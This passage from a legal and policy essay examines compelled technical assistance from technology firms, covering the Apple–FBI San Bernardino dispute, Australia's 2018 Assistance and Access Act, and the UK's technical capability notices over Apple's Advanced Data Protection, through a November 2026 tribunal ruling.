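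Apple also argued that the government had to show there was no conceivable way to search the phone without Apple. Prosecutors thought this standard was too strict. They noted that nothing in the 1977 case suggested the FBI had asked the rest of the federal government for ideas before turning to the phone company. In any case, they said, it was undisputed that the FBI could not unlock the phone by itself.

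### CALEA and the powers Congress withheld

The All Writs Act fills gaps left by other statutes, and Apple argued that there was no gap in this case. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, or CALEA, which requires phone companies to build networks that the police can tap. CALEA exempts email providers such as Lavabit, and Apple said that it was exempt too. Apple's reply quotes the hearings on the bill, where Senator Patrick Leahy asked whether the law would hold back encryption. Louis Freeh, then the FBI's director, answered that companies would only have to hand over the bits as they had them, and that if those were encrypted, "that is my problem".

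Apple then argued from Congress's inaction that lawmakers had considered the power the government wanted and withheld it. The FBI had drafted a proposal to extend CALEA, with fines and deadlines, but the Obama administration dropped it. In August 2015 Robert Litt, the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, wrote to colleagues that the mood in Congress was hostile but could change after a terrorist attack, so it was worth keeping options open.

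The government answered that CALEA deals with carriers and their switching equipment, not with data stored on a phone. It said Apple wrote iOS as a software developer, and the law does not regulate software developers. It also argued that an unpassed bill is weak evidence, since members of Congress may vote against a new power because they think the courts already have it.

The wording of CALEA helps the government on one point, because its clause on product design states only that CALEA does not authorise the police to dictate a design. The clause does not forbid a court to do so under another law. Apple's point about the failed proposal is harder to answer. If the 1789 Act already gave judges this power, it is odd that the FBI spent years seeking something similar from Congress.

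### Is a signature speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. In a passage quoted in Digital Trends' *Apple files a motion to vacate the FBI's request*, Apple argued that the order violated its rights against "compelled speech". American courts had held that computer code can be speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas to each other. On this view, making Apple's engineers write code that the company thought dangerous was like making them write an essay they disagreed with.

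Prosecutors replied that the legal system routinely compels people to speak, for example as witnesses. They added that the code was functional and that nobody outside Apple would read it. They relied mainly on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, a 2006 case in which the Supreme Court rejected law schools' objections to hosting military recruiters. They argued that any speech by Apple, like that of the schools, was incidental to what it had to do, since Apple could write whatever comments it liked in the code as long as the code worked. *Apple's motion to vacate the All Writs Act assistance order*, published by Just Security, admired Apple's account of the burden but called its free speech argument "paper-thin".

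EFF made a stronger version of the argument in a brief supporting Apple, focusing on the signature. Apple vouches for software by signing it, EFF argued, so an order to sign would make Apple endorse a program it believed to be harmful.

The government's best answer was that the public can distinguish what a company believes from what the law makes it do. That was plausible in San Bernardino, where the order was front-page news and the file would run on a dead man's phone. It would be much less plausible if a secret order made Apple sign an update for ordinary customers, who would see a valid Apple signature and have no reason to suspect that Apple objected.

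### The ruling in New York

While the California case was pending, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn ruled for Apple in a similar one. The phone belonged to a suspect in a drug case and ran iOS 7, an older version from which Apple could extract some data with tools it already had. Apple had obeyed such orders for years without objecting or asking for payment. Prosecutors applied for another on 8 October 2015, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. Orenstein questioned on his own initiative whether the All Writs Act gave him the power to grant it, and invited Apple to respond.

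On 29 February 2016 Orenstein decided that the Act did not authorise the order. The Act allows only orders that are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law", and he held that this excludes a power that Congress has considered and declined to grant. On the government's reading, a court could order anything that no statute expressly prohibits, which he thought would let courts do the work of Congress. He also found that each of the three factors from 1977 favoured Apple, and he rejected the claim that Apple's objection was merely public relations.

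Orenstein's ruling was awkward for the government, which had asked Apple for much less in New York than in California. If Apple did not have to use an existing tool, it was hard to see why it should have to write and sign a new one. Prosecutors told Pym that Orenstein had overlooked *Mountain Bell* and invented an extra test. But *Mountain Bell* was a Ninth Circuit decision that did not bind a judge in Brooklyn, and Orenstein's decision did not bind Pym.

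The U.S. Department of Justice (2016) took the New York application to a more senior judge, arguing that bills Congress had not passed could not override the established law of the All Writs Act. In April it dropped the request because someone had supplied the passcode. Orenstein's ruling therefore stands, and other judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

### The footnote about the signing key

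Pym's order left Apple's signing key with Apple. In the ninth footnote of its 10 March brief, the U.S. Department of Justice suggested that this could change. It wrote that the FBI could not alter the phone's software itself without Apple's source code (the human-readable text of its programs) and its "private electronic signature", meaning the signing key. Prosecutors had not asked for these because they thought such a request would be "less palatable to Apple", but they added that if Apple preferred to hand them over, its programmers might have less work to do. The department then cited the Lavabit ruling.

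Apple called this an implicit threat with "catastrophic security implications". Joseph Lorenzo Hall, chief technologist at the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, told Fortune (2016) that it would be "pretty terrible".

In the footnote, the government used Apple's own objection against it. Apple had objected to having to write code, but copying a key takes almost no work. A judge who counts only the firm's labour would find a key handover less burdensome than compelled signing, even though it is far more dangerous for customers. With the source code and the signing key, the government could have made software for any iPhone that accepted that key, without Apple's knowledge. A judge who also counts the risk to other users would reach the opposite result, so the dispute over which harms belong in the test matters even more for a key handover than for compelled signing.

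Two pages after the footnote, the same brief called the source code and signing key "the keys to the kingdom" to show that Apple could guard dangerous things. The danger of their getting out is also a good reason not to make Apple hand them over.

It is unclear whether the threat would have worked. emptywheel's *DOJ's Clear Threat to Go After Apple's Source Code* (2016) points to another passage in the brief, where prosecutors repeated Apple's suggestion that government engineers would not know its software well enough to disable the features even with the code and keys. They did so to show that they needed Apple's help, but it undercuts the alternative in the footnote. The Lavabit citation was also weak support, because the appeals court in that case had declined to decide whether the demand for keys was lawful. The threat may still have had some value as a bargaining tool, since prosecutors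 were warning Apple that if it resisted a narrow order, the next one might be worse.

### How the case ended

Pym had set a hearing for 22 March. The day before, prosecutors asked her to postpone it because an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. On 28 March they reported that the method had worked. Pym cancelled the original order in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2016) without ever ruling on Apple's objections.

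The FBI had bought an exploit, a method that uses software flaws to get past a device's protections. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the seller was Azimuth Security, a small Australian firm. According to the Post, the method began with a flaw in code that handled accessories plugged into the phone's charging port, took control of the phone's processor from there, and tried passcodes without triggering the auto-erase feature. It did much the same as the software Pym had ordered, but without Apple's signature.

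In April 2016 Comey said that the FBI had paid more for the exploit than he would earn in his remaining seven years and four months as director, an amount Reuters calculated at about $1.3 million. Senator Dianne Feinstein later put the price at $900,000. At either price, the exploit probably cost more than paying Apple for the work, since 40 person-weeks would come to $200,000 even at $5,000 a week for each engineer.

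The exploit was also less useful to the FBI than a precedent would have been. Comey said it worked only on a narrow range of phones, and newer models already had a separate processor enforcing the limits on guesses. However, buying it did not establish that the government could force a vendor to help. The FBI said it had not acquired the technical details, so it could not pass them on to Apple, and other iPhones kept the flaw until someone found and fixed it.

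The phone itself reportedly contained little of importance.

In March 2018 the Justice Department's Inspector General reported on whether the FBI had misled Congress and the court about needing Apple's help. The Inspector General found that the statements were accurate when officials made them, but that the FBI had not looked hard enough beforehand for another way into the phone. The unit in charge of opening it had not asked for help from a second unit, which worked with outside hacking firms. That second unit's chief began asking his suppliers only shortly before prosecutors went to court. He found that one had been working on a solution for months and was about 90% finished.

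According to the report, the chief of the first unit was also unhappy when the exploit arrived, because it ended the case against Apple. Amy Hess, a senior official, had worried that the chief did not want a technical solution and was holding out for a favourable ruling. The Inspector General did not find that anyone had hidden a working method. Even so, the report badly weakens the government's claim that it needed Apple's help, because prosecutors told Pym that no other means existed before the FBI had finished asking its own suppliers.

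### Later US rulings

Two later cases came close to the question that Pym left open. In *United States v. Blake* (2017), the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states upheld a 2014 All Writs Act order requiring Apple to help the FBI get past the passcode on an iPad. The judges applied the factors from 1977 and found that Apple was closely enough connected to the case and that the burden was reasonable. The ruling is better authority for the government than anything it could cite in 2016, because it concerns a device maker and comes from an appeals court. But the convicted defendants brought the challenge, and Apple had not objected to the order. In its San Bernardino reply, Apple had distinguished that order as one for help through existing means, so the ruling offers little guidance on a firm that refuses to write and sign new software.

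In the second case, according to a 2018 Reuters report, prosecutors investigating the MS-13 gang in Fresno, California, tried to make Facebook wiretap voice calls on its Messenger app. Facebook said the calls were end-to-end encrypted and that it would have to rewrite the software to comply. The judge refused to hold Facebook in contempt, but the court kept the reasoning sealed, so other companies cannot rely on that reasoning.

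The FBI has also had less reason to take Apple to court when it could unlock phones by other means. After a gunman killed three people at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, in December 2019, Apple handed over data from his online accounts but did not unlock his two iPhones. The attorney general, William Barr, publicly criticised the company, but the FBI did not take it to court. The FBI spent about four months developing its own way into the phones and announced in May 2020 that it had succeeded.

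## Australia's 2018 assistance and access law

In December 2018, Australia's parliament passed a modern law, the Assistance and Access Act, whereas US prosecutors had to rely on the All Writs Act of 1789. Both main parties supported it on a final sitting day that InnovationAus' *Govt backtracks on plan to extend encryption powers to corruption watchdogs* calls chaotic. The Act added Part 15 to the Telecommunications Act 1997, which lets police and intelligence agencies ask or order a technology firm to help them, and lets the Attorney-General order a firm to build the means to help.

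The law covers far more than phone companies. According to the Federal Register of Legislation (2025), it applies to anyone who provides an online service with at least one user in Australia, makes phones or computers for use there, or updates software that can run on equipment connected to an Australian network. Apple's argument in California that it was too far removed from the case would not help much against such a broad definition. The definition also includes makers of some components, so it may cover AI chipmakers.

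### Requests, assistance notices and capability notices

Part 15 has three instruments. The agencies that can use them include ASIO, the domestic security service, and the "interception agencies" (federal and state police and various crime and anti-corruption commissions). The foreign intelligence service (ASIS) and the signals intelligence agency (ASD) can only request voluntary assistance.

| | Technical assistance request | Technical assistance notice | Technical capability notice |
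|---|---|---|---|
| Must the firm comply? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who issues it | The head of ASIO, ASIS, ASD or an interception agency | The head of ASIO or an interception agency | The Attorney-General, when ASIO or an interception agency asks |
| Who else must approve | Nobody | The federal police commissioner, if a state or territory agency issues it | The communications minister |
| What it can cover | Help the firm can already give, or new abilities | Help the firm can already give | Help the firm can already give, or new abilities with one exception |
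| How long it lasts | 90 days unless it gives another date | 90 days by default, 12 months at most | 180 days by default, 12 months at most |

The agency or the Attorney-General can extend a notice beyond 12 months if the firm agrees. The capability notice has the same name as the UK notice but comes from a separate law.

Section 317E lists the "acts or things" that a notice may require. The first is removing electronic protection, including encryption and authentication, that the firm itself applied. Others are providing technical information, installing or using software, helping an agency access a device or service, helping to modify or develop a technology, and changing or replacing a service. A firm may also have to help conceal a covert operation, but not by making false statements or acting dishonestly. The list is exhaustive for the two kinds of notice but only illustrative for requests.

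The exception in the table is the first item on the list, removing electronic protection. A capability notice can make a firm build the means to give any other kind of listed help, so an agency can order a firm to remove protection only if the firm already knows how. If Telegram was right that it could not decrypt its secret chats, an Australian agency could not have used a notice to demand what the FSB wanted from it.

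Whoever issues a notice must be satisfied that its demands are reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible, and must consider whether some other form of help would intrude less on people who are not under investigation. Police still need a warrant to read a suspect's messages, and they use a notice under Part 15 to make the firm help them carry it out. The firm should neither profit from a notice nor bear the reasonable costs of complying, unless it agrees to other terms or the issuer declares that this arrangement would be against the public interest.

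### Penalties and secrecy

A company that could comply with a notice but does not faces a civil penalty of up to 47,619 penalty units, the measure Australian law uses for fines. An individual provider faces up to 238. A unit was worth A$210 when the law passed, so the maximum for a company was just under A$10 million, and the value of a unit has risen since. That could ruin a firm like Lavabit, but it is less than Apple's revenue in an hour. A firm has a defence if the notice required it to act in another country and doing so would have broken that country's law. Separate penalty rules apply to phone and internet carriers.

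Under the law's secrecy rules, an employee who reveals the contents or even the existence of a notice or voluntary request can go to prison for up to five years. Employees may still talk to lawyers, courts and the official oversight bodies. A firm may publish how many requests and notices of each type it received over a period of at least six months, but it may not break the totals down by agency, and it needs the issuer's permission to disclose more. The public could read the order and both sides' arguments in the San Bernardino case, but an Australian customer whose phone received a special update would probably never hear of it from the vendor.

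### The ban on systemic weaknesses

No request or notice may have the effect of making a firm build a systemic weakness into a form of electronic protection, or of stopping it from fixing one. A notice has no legal effect to the extent that it would do either. Section 317B defines a systemic weakness as one that "affects a whole class of technology", but does not define "class of technology".

The definition excludes a weakness that the firm introduces selectively to a "target technology" connected with a particular person, even if no one knows who that person is. A target technology can be one person's phone, the software on it, or a particular update to that software.

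Section 317ZG also extends the ban on systemic weaknesses to building a new decryption capability and to any action that would make "systemic methods of authentication or encryption less effective". Even a selective weakness is banned if it is likely to jeopardise the security of information that anyone else holds. A weakness jeopardises that security if it creates a material risk that an unauthorised third party could access otherwise secure information.

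A firm normally has at least 28 days to respond to a proposed capability notice. If it asks for an independent assessment within that time, the Attorney-General must appoint two assessors, a retired judge and a technical expert with a security clearance. They consider whether the notice is lawful, feasible and proportionate, and whether a less intrusive measure would work. They must give the most weight to whether the notice would breach the ban on systemic weaknesses. The Attorney-General must take their report into account but can issue the notice anyway.

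Firms have no right to an assessment of an assistance notice. The agency head judges whether the notice is lawful, after consulting the firm unless the matter is urgent. The firm can complain to an oversight body or go to court. The government's annual report on these powers, the Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979* (2026), lists judicial review among the safeguards, but the 2018 amendments made it harder to use. Their text, on the Cyber Policy Portal, adds decisions under Part 15 to the schedule of decisions that Australia's main judicial review statute does not cover. A firm must therefore rely on the courts' more general powers and cannot use the statute to demand written reasons.

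### Signed software for one phone

Suppose Australian police have a warrant to search a phone like Farook's and want software that removes its passcode limits, signed for that phone alone. The weakness would affect only one person's phone, which fits the exception for target technologies. A stolen copy would not run on other phones, so it would put little of anyone else's data at risk. Apple's worry about repeated orders would also matter little, because the test concerns access by unauthorised third parties, and police with a fresh warrant and notice are authorised.

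The ban therefore seems to allow this kind of compelled signing, although the clause on decryption leaves some doubt. That clause has no exception for target technologies, so read literally, it prohibits any new decryption capability, even for a single phone. The police could answer that the software decrypts nothing and only lets them guess the passcode. They could also argue that the clause clarifies a ban on systemic weaknesses, and that a tool for one phone is not systemic.

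The police would also have to choose the right notice. If the vendor already had the software, as Apple did for the older phone in the Brooklyn case, an assistance notice would be enough. If the vendor had to write the software, the police would probably need a capability notice, which cannot require a firm to build a way to remove electronic protection. The vendor could argue that this exclusion covers the work because passcode limits are part of the phone's authentication. The police could describe the same work as helping them access a device or modifying a technology, neither of which the law excludes. Part 15 has no rule for an act that fits several items on the list.

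An Australian vendor would probably have to sign a tool it already had, but would have a reasonable case against being forced to write a new one. Apple drew a similar distinction in California between using an existing ability and creating one.

### A copy of the signing key

Section 317E does not mention keys, but an agency that wanted a vendor's signing key might call it "technical information", a term Part 15 leaves undefined. The ban on systemic weaknesses should still prevent the handover. Checking a signature is a form of authentication, and once the state has a copy of the key, a valid signature no longer shows that the vendor released the software. Handing over the key therefore seems to make a systemic method of authentication less effective, which the ban covers. The exception for target technologies would not help the agency, because a signing key is not connected with a particular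 person.

An agency could reply that copying a key builds nothing into any device, but this argument is weak because the ban covers any action that makes authentication less effective, even if the firm changes no device. The agency could also argue that a well-guarded copy creates no material risk. That depends on how far one trusts the agency's security, and if the demand came in an assistance notice, the agency's own head would make that judgement. The vendor could still refuse, and argue in any penalty case that the notice had no legal effect.

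The same reasoning would probably protect the TLS keys that the FBI demanded from Lavabit, since all its customers shared them. But the ban would be unlikely to stop an agency from demanding a temporary key for one suspect's connection, because handing it over exposes nobody else's information.

### How often agencies use the powers

Law enforcement agencies used the powers 11 times in 2019–20, the first full year, according to iTnews' *Law enforcement used encryption-busting laws 11 times last year*. InnovationAus' *Use of encryption powers doubles but still no terrorism cases* reports 30 uses in 2021–22 and 66 in 2022–23, when all were voluntary requests. The Department of Home Affairs counts 60 requests and two assistance notices in 2023–24, then 58 requests and no notices in 2024–25. Police in New South Wales made 43 of the 58. Homicide accounted for 23, illegal drugs for 11 and terrorism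 for two.

The two notices were the first from the federal police. Only the New South Wales police had used compulsion before, according to InnovationAus' *AFP uses encryption powers to order technical assistance*. In November 2026, Andrew Warnes of the Department of Home Affairs told Canadian senators studying a similar bill that 99% of the notices had been voluntary and that Australia had never issued a capability notice (Bronskill, 2026, *Australian 'lawful access' system relies on co-operation, official tells senators*).

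The official counts differ. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who inspects the police's use of the powers, found 69 requests for 2023–24, according to Cyber Daily. The department counted nine fewer. iTnews' *Police agencies duplicate technical requests to comms providers* reports that the Ombudsman found no notices, while the department counted two. The department's figures also exclude ASIO, which reports its totals separately.

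The figures Warnes presented as evidence of cooperation would look much the same if firms helped only to avoid a notice. A firm that turns down a request for something it can already do may receive an assistance notice for the same thing. The request protects it from civil lawsuits just as the notice would, and also lets it negotiate a contract. A firm that would refuse if agencies could not compel it therefore has good reason to agree.

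The agency doesn't have to mention compulsion for this to work, although ASIO's head, Mike Burgess, did so publicly in 2024, when he said he might use the law to force companies to open encrypted chats. In June 2026, he warned more generally of "concurrent, cascading and compounding threats" from autocratic regimes, hackers and extremists (Jose, 2026, *Australia's security environment degrading, spy chief warns*).

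Agencies have their own reasons to prefer requests. Through a request, an agency can ask a firm to build something new without the approval of two ministers, a 28-day consultation or any risk of an independent assessment. The agency can also ask for a new way to remove electronic protection, which it cannot do through a capability notice, as long as the result is not a systemic weakness. So firms may have built new capabilities for Australian agencies despite the absence of capability notices, and a firm that had done so could not announce it.

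The Ombudsman's findings also suggest that agencies do not always need the help they ask for. Several agencies asked firms for the same assistance, perhaps because the secrecy rules kept them from learning about each other's requests. The Queensland and federal police made requests when they could already get access by other means, much as the FBI had gone to court before it finished asking its own suppliers.

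### The Renwick review and what followed

Apple told parliament before the vote that the bill was dangerously ambiguous. Fastmail, an email provider based in Melbourne, said in 2019 that it was losing customers because of the law. The most common complaint from outside government was that agencies and ministers could issue notices without independent approval.

James Renwick examined these objections in 2020 as Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, an official who reviews Australia's security laws. His report, *A report concerning the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access)*, concludes that the powers were, with minor exceptions, necessary or likely to be necessary. But Renwick thought the law would be proportionate only if parliament changed who issues the notices. He wanted to transfer that power from agency heads and the Attorney-General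 to a tribunal, which could rule independently on technical questions such as what counts as a systemic weakness. A retired judge with access to technical advice would help to approve notices and monitor how agencies used them. Renwick also wanted parliament to amend the definitions, but he was content to leave voluntary requests largely as they were.

The government replied that the law already put enough conditions on notices and that oversight worked well. It also argued that a notice gives an agency only technical access, and that the agency still needs a warrant to obtain the content of anyone's messages. Renwick rejected this distinction. He thought the virtual world needed stronger safeguards than the physical one, because digital powers can damage public trust and the effects of technology are wide and hard to foresee.

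He was right that a warrant doesn't solve the problem. The person who issues a warrant considers whether the police have good enough reason to search a suspect's phone, not whether the software for that search could endanger other customers. Nobody outside the agencies has to consider that danger before they issue an assistance notice.

Parliament's intelligence and security committee, the PJCIS, was more cautious. Its December 2021 *Review of TOLA Assistance and Access Regime* (TOLA is short for the Act's full title) recommended keeping the powers with more safeguards. According to InnovationAus, the committee asked the government only to consider a tribunal and a commissioner. It also asked for a review of the law's effect on the local technology industry within three years, and for the removal of the term "systemic vulnerability", which the law defines in the same way as "systemic weakness".

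In March 2025 the statute still contained that term, and agency heads and the Attorney-General still issued the notices. It did give anti-corruption commissions these powers, as Renwick had recommended, although the Department of Home Affairs wrote in its latest report that Part 15 leaves them out. A similarly named bill that went to the committee in August 2025 would amend three other statutes, according to PJCIS's *Government Response* page. The industry's latest dispute with lawmakers is over separate, proposed online safety rules. In October 2026 the CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications firms, urged lawmakers to protect strong encryption in those rules.

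## The UK's technical capability notices and the Apple iCloud case

On 19 November 2026, a tribunal confirmed that the UK had issued a capability notice to Apple. Australia says it has never issued one. The UK issues these notices under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, which goes further than the Australian law. It lets a minister require a firm to keep the means of removing its own encryption, and it has no ban on systemic weaknesses.

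### Who can receive a notice and what it can require

The Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary, can give a notice to a postal operator, a telecommunications operator or anyone planning to become one. The definitions in the Act's *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* extend well beyond phone companies to include anyone who offers people in the UK a service for creating, managing or storing communications that travel over a network, and "communications" includes data of any kind. Apple therefore counts as a telecommunications operator because it runs iCloud, its online storage service, whether or not making phones would be enough. It is less clear whether chipmakers count. A notice can go to a firm abroad and require it to act abroad.

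A notice can impose only the kinds of obligation listed in *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*. For interception, a notice may require a firm to be able to act within one working day of receiving a warrant and pass on messages in near real time. The firm may also need the capacity to intercept the communications of one in every 10,000 of its UK customers at once, or 3,000 people for a service with 30 million UK users. Where reasonably practicable, it must hand over only what the warrant covers.

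Under the regulations, a firm may also have to keep the ability to remove electronic protection, such as encryption, that it applied or had applied on its behalf, where this is reasonably practicable. Alternatively, it may have to let the agency with the warrant remove the protection, for example by supplying a decryption key.

If a user encrypts a file with separate software before uploading it, the storage firm did not apply that protection and has no duty to remove it. End-to-end encryption is harder to classify, because the user's device holds the keys but the firm wrote the encryption software. The regulations don't settle who applies the protection in that case. They separately allow a duty to disclose content in intelligible form where reasonably practicable, so the government has an argument whether the protection is attributed to the user or the firm.

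### From the minister's decision to a review

Before giving a notice, the minister must consult the firm and consider the likely benefits, the number of users, the technical feasibility and cost of compliance, and any other effect on the firm. These listed matters do not include the security of the firm's other customers, although section 2 of the Act separately requires ministers to have regard to the public interest in secure telecommunication systems. The minister must also judge the notice to be proportionate, and necessary to ensure that the firm can give the help a warrant might later require.

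A Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge who oversees surveillance powers, must then approve the minister's decision. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review to the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality, checking whether they were lawful and reasonable rather than deciding the matter afresh. If the commissioner refuses approval, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the office, to decide.

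This is closer to what Renwick wanted for Australia than to what Australia has. But the Act gives the firm no right to address the judicial commissioner at this stage, so the commissioner may learn of its technical objections only through the minister.

A firm that receives the notice must comply, and neither the firm nor its staff may reveal that the notice exists without the minister's permission. The government must pay some of the cost of complying. Under section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, as in force in August 2026, the minister enforces the duties to comply and to keep the notice secret by asking a civil court for an injunction. Unlike the Australian law, the section sets no fine or prison term, but a firm that defies an injunction is in contempt of court.

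The minister can ask for an injunction against a firm outside the UK only if the notice concerns interception or communications data (records of who contacted whom, when and how). A notice about equipment interference, the Act's term for hacking into devices, legally binds a foreign firm, but section 255 gives the minister no way to enforce it abroad.

A firm that objects can refer the notice back to the minister. The minister must then consult the Technical Advisory Board, which looks at the technical demands and the cost, and a Judicial Commissioner, who looks at proportionality. The firm can give evidence to both. The minister can then revoke the notice, or change or confirm it with the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval. Until the review ends, the firm doesn't have to comply with the parts it disputes. It can also complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court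 for surveillance disputes.

### The notice and the warrant

The explanatory note to *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* describes the purpose of a notice as ensuring that a firm is able to help with warrants. A notice does not allow anyone to read a message, so the police still need separate legal authority to get a suspect's messages, as in Australia. Without a notice, the firm might truthfully answer a warrant by saying that it has no key.

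The government defends the power by citing this distinction, since a warrant limits whose data the police may read. As with any capability order, however, the effect on security begins with the notice and reaches every customer. The warrant concerns only the suspect, so the commissioner who approves the notice is the only judge who has to consider other customers before it takes effect.

### What the 2024 amendments added

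Parliament changed these rules in the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024.

| | Original Act | After the 2024 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| How long a notice lasts | No fixed limit | Two years, unless the minister renews it or adds to it with a commissioner's approval |
| What the firm may do during a review | Disregard the disputed demands and change its service as it likes | Disregard the disputed demands, but make no change that would reduce its ability to help |
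| How long a review may take | No fixed limit | A period set by regulations, which the minister can sometimes extend |
| When a firm must report planned changes | Only if a technical capability notice requires it | Also if the minister gives it a separate notice about changes |
| Systems run entirely from abroad | Covered if their owner serves people in the UK | Also covered if another company uses them to serve people in the UK |

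Under the new section 258A, the minister can give the separate notice about changes only to a firm that has already helped with a warrant, authorisation or notice under the Act. The minister must consult the firm and consider the notice necessary and proportionate, but does not need a commissioner's approval. The firm must keep the notice secret and, if it plans a change of a kind the notice specifies, must report the change a reasonable time before making it.

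Section 258A, combined with the freeze during a review, gives the minister something close to a veto. Suppose a firm reports that it will introduce end-to-end encryption for its customers' backups in six months. The minister can use that time to prepare a technical capability notice requiring the firm to keep its ability to decrypt backups, and to get the notice approved. If the firm accepts the notice, it cannot launch the feature, and if it asks for a review, it cannot launch until the review is over. Under the original Act, the firm could have launched during the review, and the minister would then have had to make it withdraw a feature customers were already using.

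The freeze applies only to services covered by the notice, and only to changes that would make the firm less able to help, so most updates could continue. Read literally, though, it could delay a security fix that would remove the firm's means of giving access. Under Australian law, a notice can't prevent a firm from fixing a systemic weakness, but the British provisions contain no such exception.

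### Advanced Data Protection and the first notice

Apple normally keeps keys to much of what its customers store in iCloud, including their phone backups. It can therefore restore the data for a customer who forgets a password, and can also give it to the police, which is how the FBI got Farook's old backups. In 2022 Apple introduced an optional setting called Advanced Data Protection (ADP). ADP creates and stores the keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read the data even when it receives a lawful request (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

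On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had served Apple with a notice in January. As summarised by Singh and Johnson (2025) in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the newspaper said the notice demanded a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, which had no known precedent in a major democracy. It also said Apple would probably stop offering encrypted storage in the UK, but that this would not satisfy a demand for access to accounts in other countries.

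Later that month Apple began to withdraw ADP from UK customers. New users could not turn it on. Apple said it could not switch the setting off for existing users, who would eventually have to do so themselves to keep their iCloud accounts. It did not confirm the reason, and if the reason was a notice, the secrecy rule would have stopped it from saying so. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes Apple as saying it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and never would.

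News reports disagree about whether Apple complied with the notice by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection (ADP) in the UK. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* suggests that it effectively did, while Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* says Apple withdrew the feature rather than comply. Both could be right if the notice covered accounts worldwide, as the press reported. Without ADP, Apple holds the keys to British customers' backups and can answer a warrant for them. But ADP remained available everywhere else, so the withdrawal did not give the UK access to the backups of foreign users who had turned it on.

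Apple also took the government to the tribunal. The Home Office asked for the case to be kept completely secret, and even left off the public list of hearings. Singh and Johnson thought a completely secret hearing would be "a truly extraordinary step", and they listed it without naming the parties. The day before the 14 March hearing, the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty and two individuals filed their own claim.

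On 7 April the judges refused to keep the parties' names and the subject of the case secret. They had little discretion to refuse, because the tribunal must accept a minister's assessment of a risk to national security unless it is irrational or legally flawed. They did not say whether Apple had received a notice.

### US pressure and the second notice

Most of the public pressure on the British government came from Washington. On 25 February 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote to two members of Congress that such a demand would be a "clear and egregious violation" of Americans' privacy and would create a weakness for hostile states to exploit. Two days later President Trump met the prime minister and then told The Spectator that the demand was like something "you hear about with China".

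US critics also had a legal argument. The two countries' agreement on sharing data for investigations bars each from intentionally targeting the other's citizens, and a demand covering Americans' data appeared to contradict it, according to The Record. The British government could have answered that a notice targets nobody and that the agreement would limit any later warrants. That would be a fair reply about targeting, but it would not answer Gabbard's point about security, because the weakness would exist before anyone issued a warrant.

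In July 2025 a British official told the Financial Times that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On 19 August Gabbard announced on X that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, for British users only. Two senior British government figures told the newspaper that Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw it. *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, dates the second notice to July, but it may have confused the notice with Apple's second claim, which was filed that month.

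The Act made the switch easy, since the minister can revoke a notice and then give the same firm another one. Later in October the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed. Apple told Computer Weekly that it still could not offer ADP in the UK and was "gravely disappointed".

American pressure therefore seems to have changed whose data the UK demanded, but Apple's British customers, who had lost ADP under the first notice, did not get it back under the second. Even the narrower scope is uncertain. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* asks whether a "British user" is a citizen, a resident or anyone in the country. The answer would decide whether the order covers an American living in London or a British citizen living in New York.

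### The ruling of November 2026

Apple filed its second claim in July 2026. By then the government had refused for well over a year to confirm or deny the notice. In February, ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision by the UK's information regulator, allowed the Home Office to refuse to tell a member of the public whether it held any information about a notice to Apple. The regulator relied on an exemption for information connected with the security services, which applies without proof that disclosure would cause harm.

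In a letter to the tribunal dated 11 September, Senator Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson complained that the UK had let Apple brief the US vice president, the attorney general and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress (Senator Wyden's office, 2026). They objected to a foreign government deciding which branch of the US government Apple could inform.

At a hearing on 17 September the government argued that confirming the notice would help hostile actors. The campaign groups called its refusal "farcical". In their judgment of 19 November 2026 ([2026] UKIPTrib 9), Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson explained that the question would affect how much of the full hearing could take place in public and how much evidence the parties could exchange openly.

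The judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice, holding that the government had not shown that confirmation would damage national security. Stanciuc (2026) sets out their reasons in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*. They found that officials had briefed The Times and the Financial Times about the order, and that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the briefings. The Home Office said its leak investigations had found no source, but gave the tribunal no details of them. The government also departed from the policy by allowing Apple to brief US officials. The judges noted that anyone could find out about the notice by asking Google's chatbot.

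Those reasons are specific to Apple. In *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, a note from a barristers' chambers with members on both sides, Crane (2026) likewise stresses that the government had already departed from its own policy. A smaller firm could not make the same argument if newspapers had never reported its notice. The ruling also left the contents of the notice secret for now, and the judges gave further reasons in two judgments that the public cannot read.

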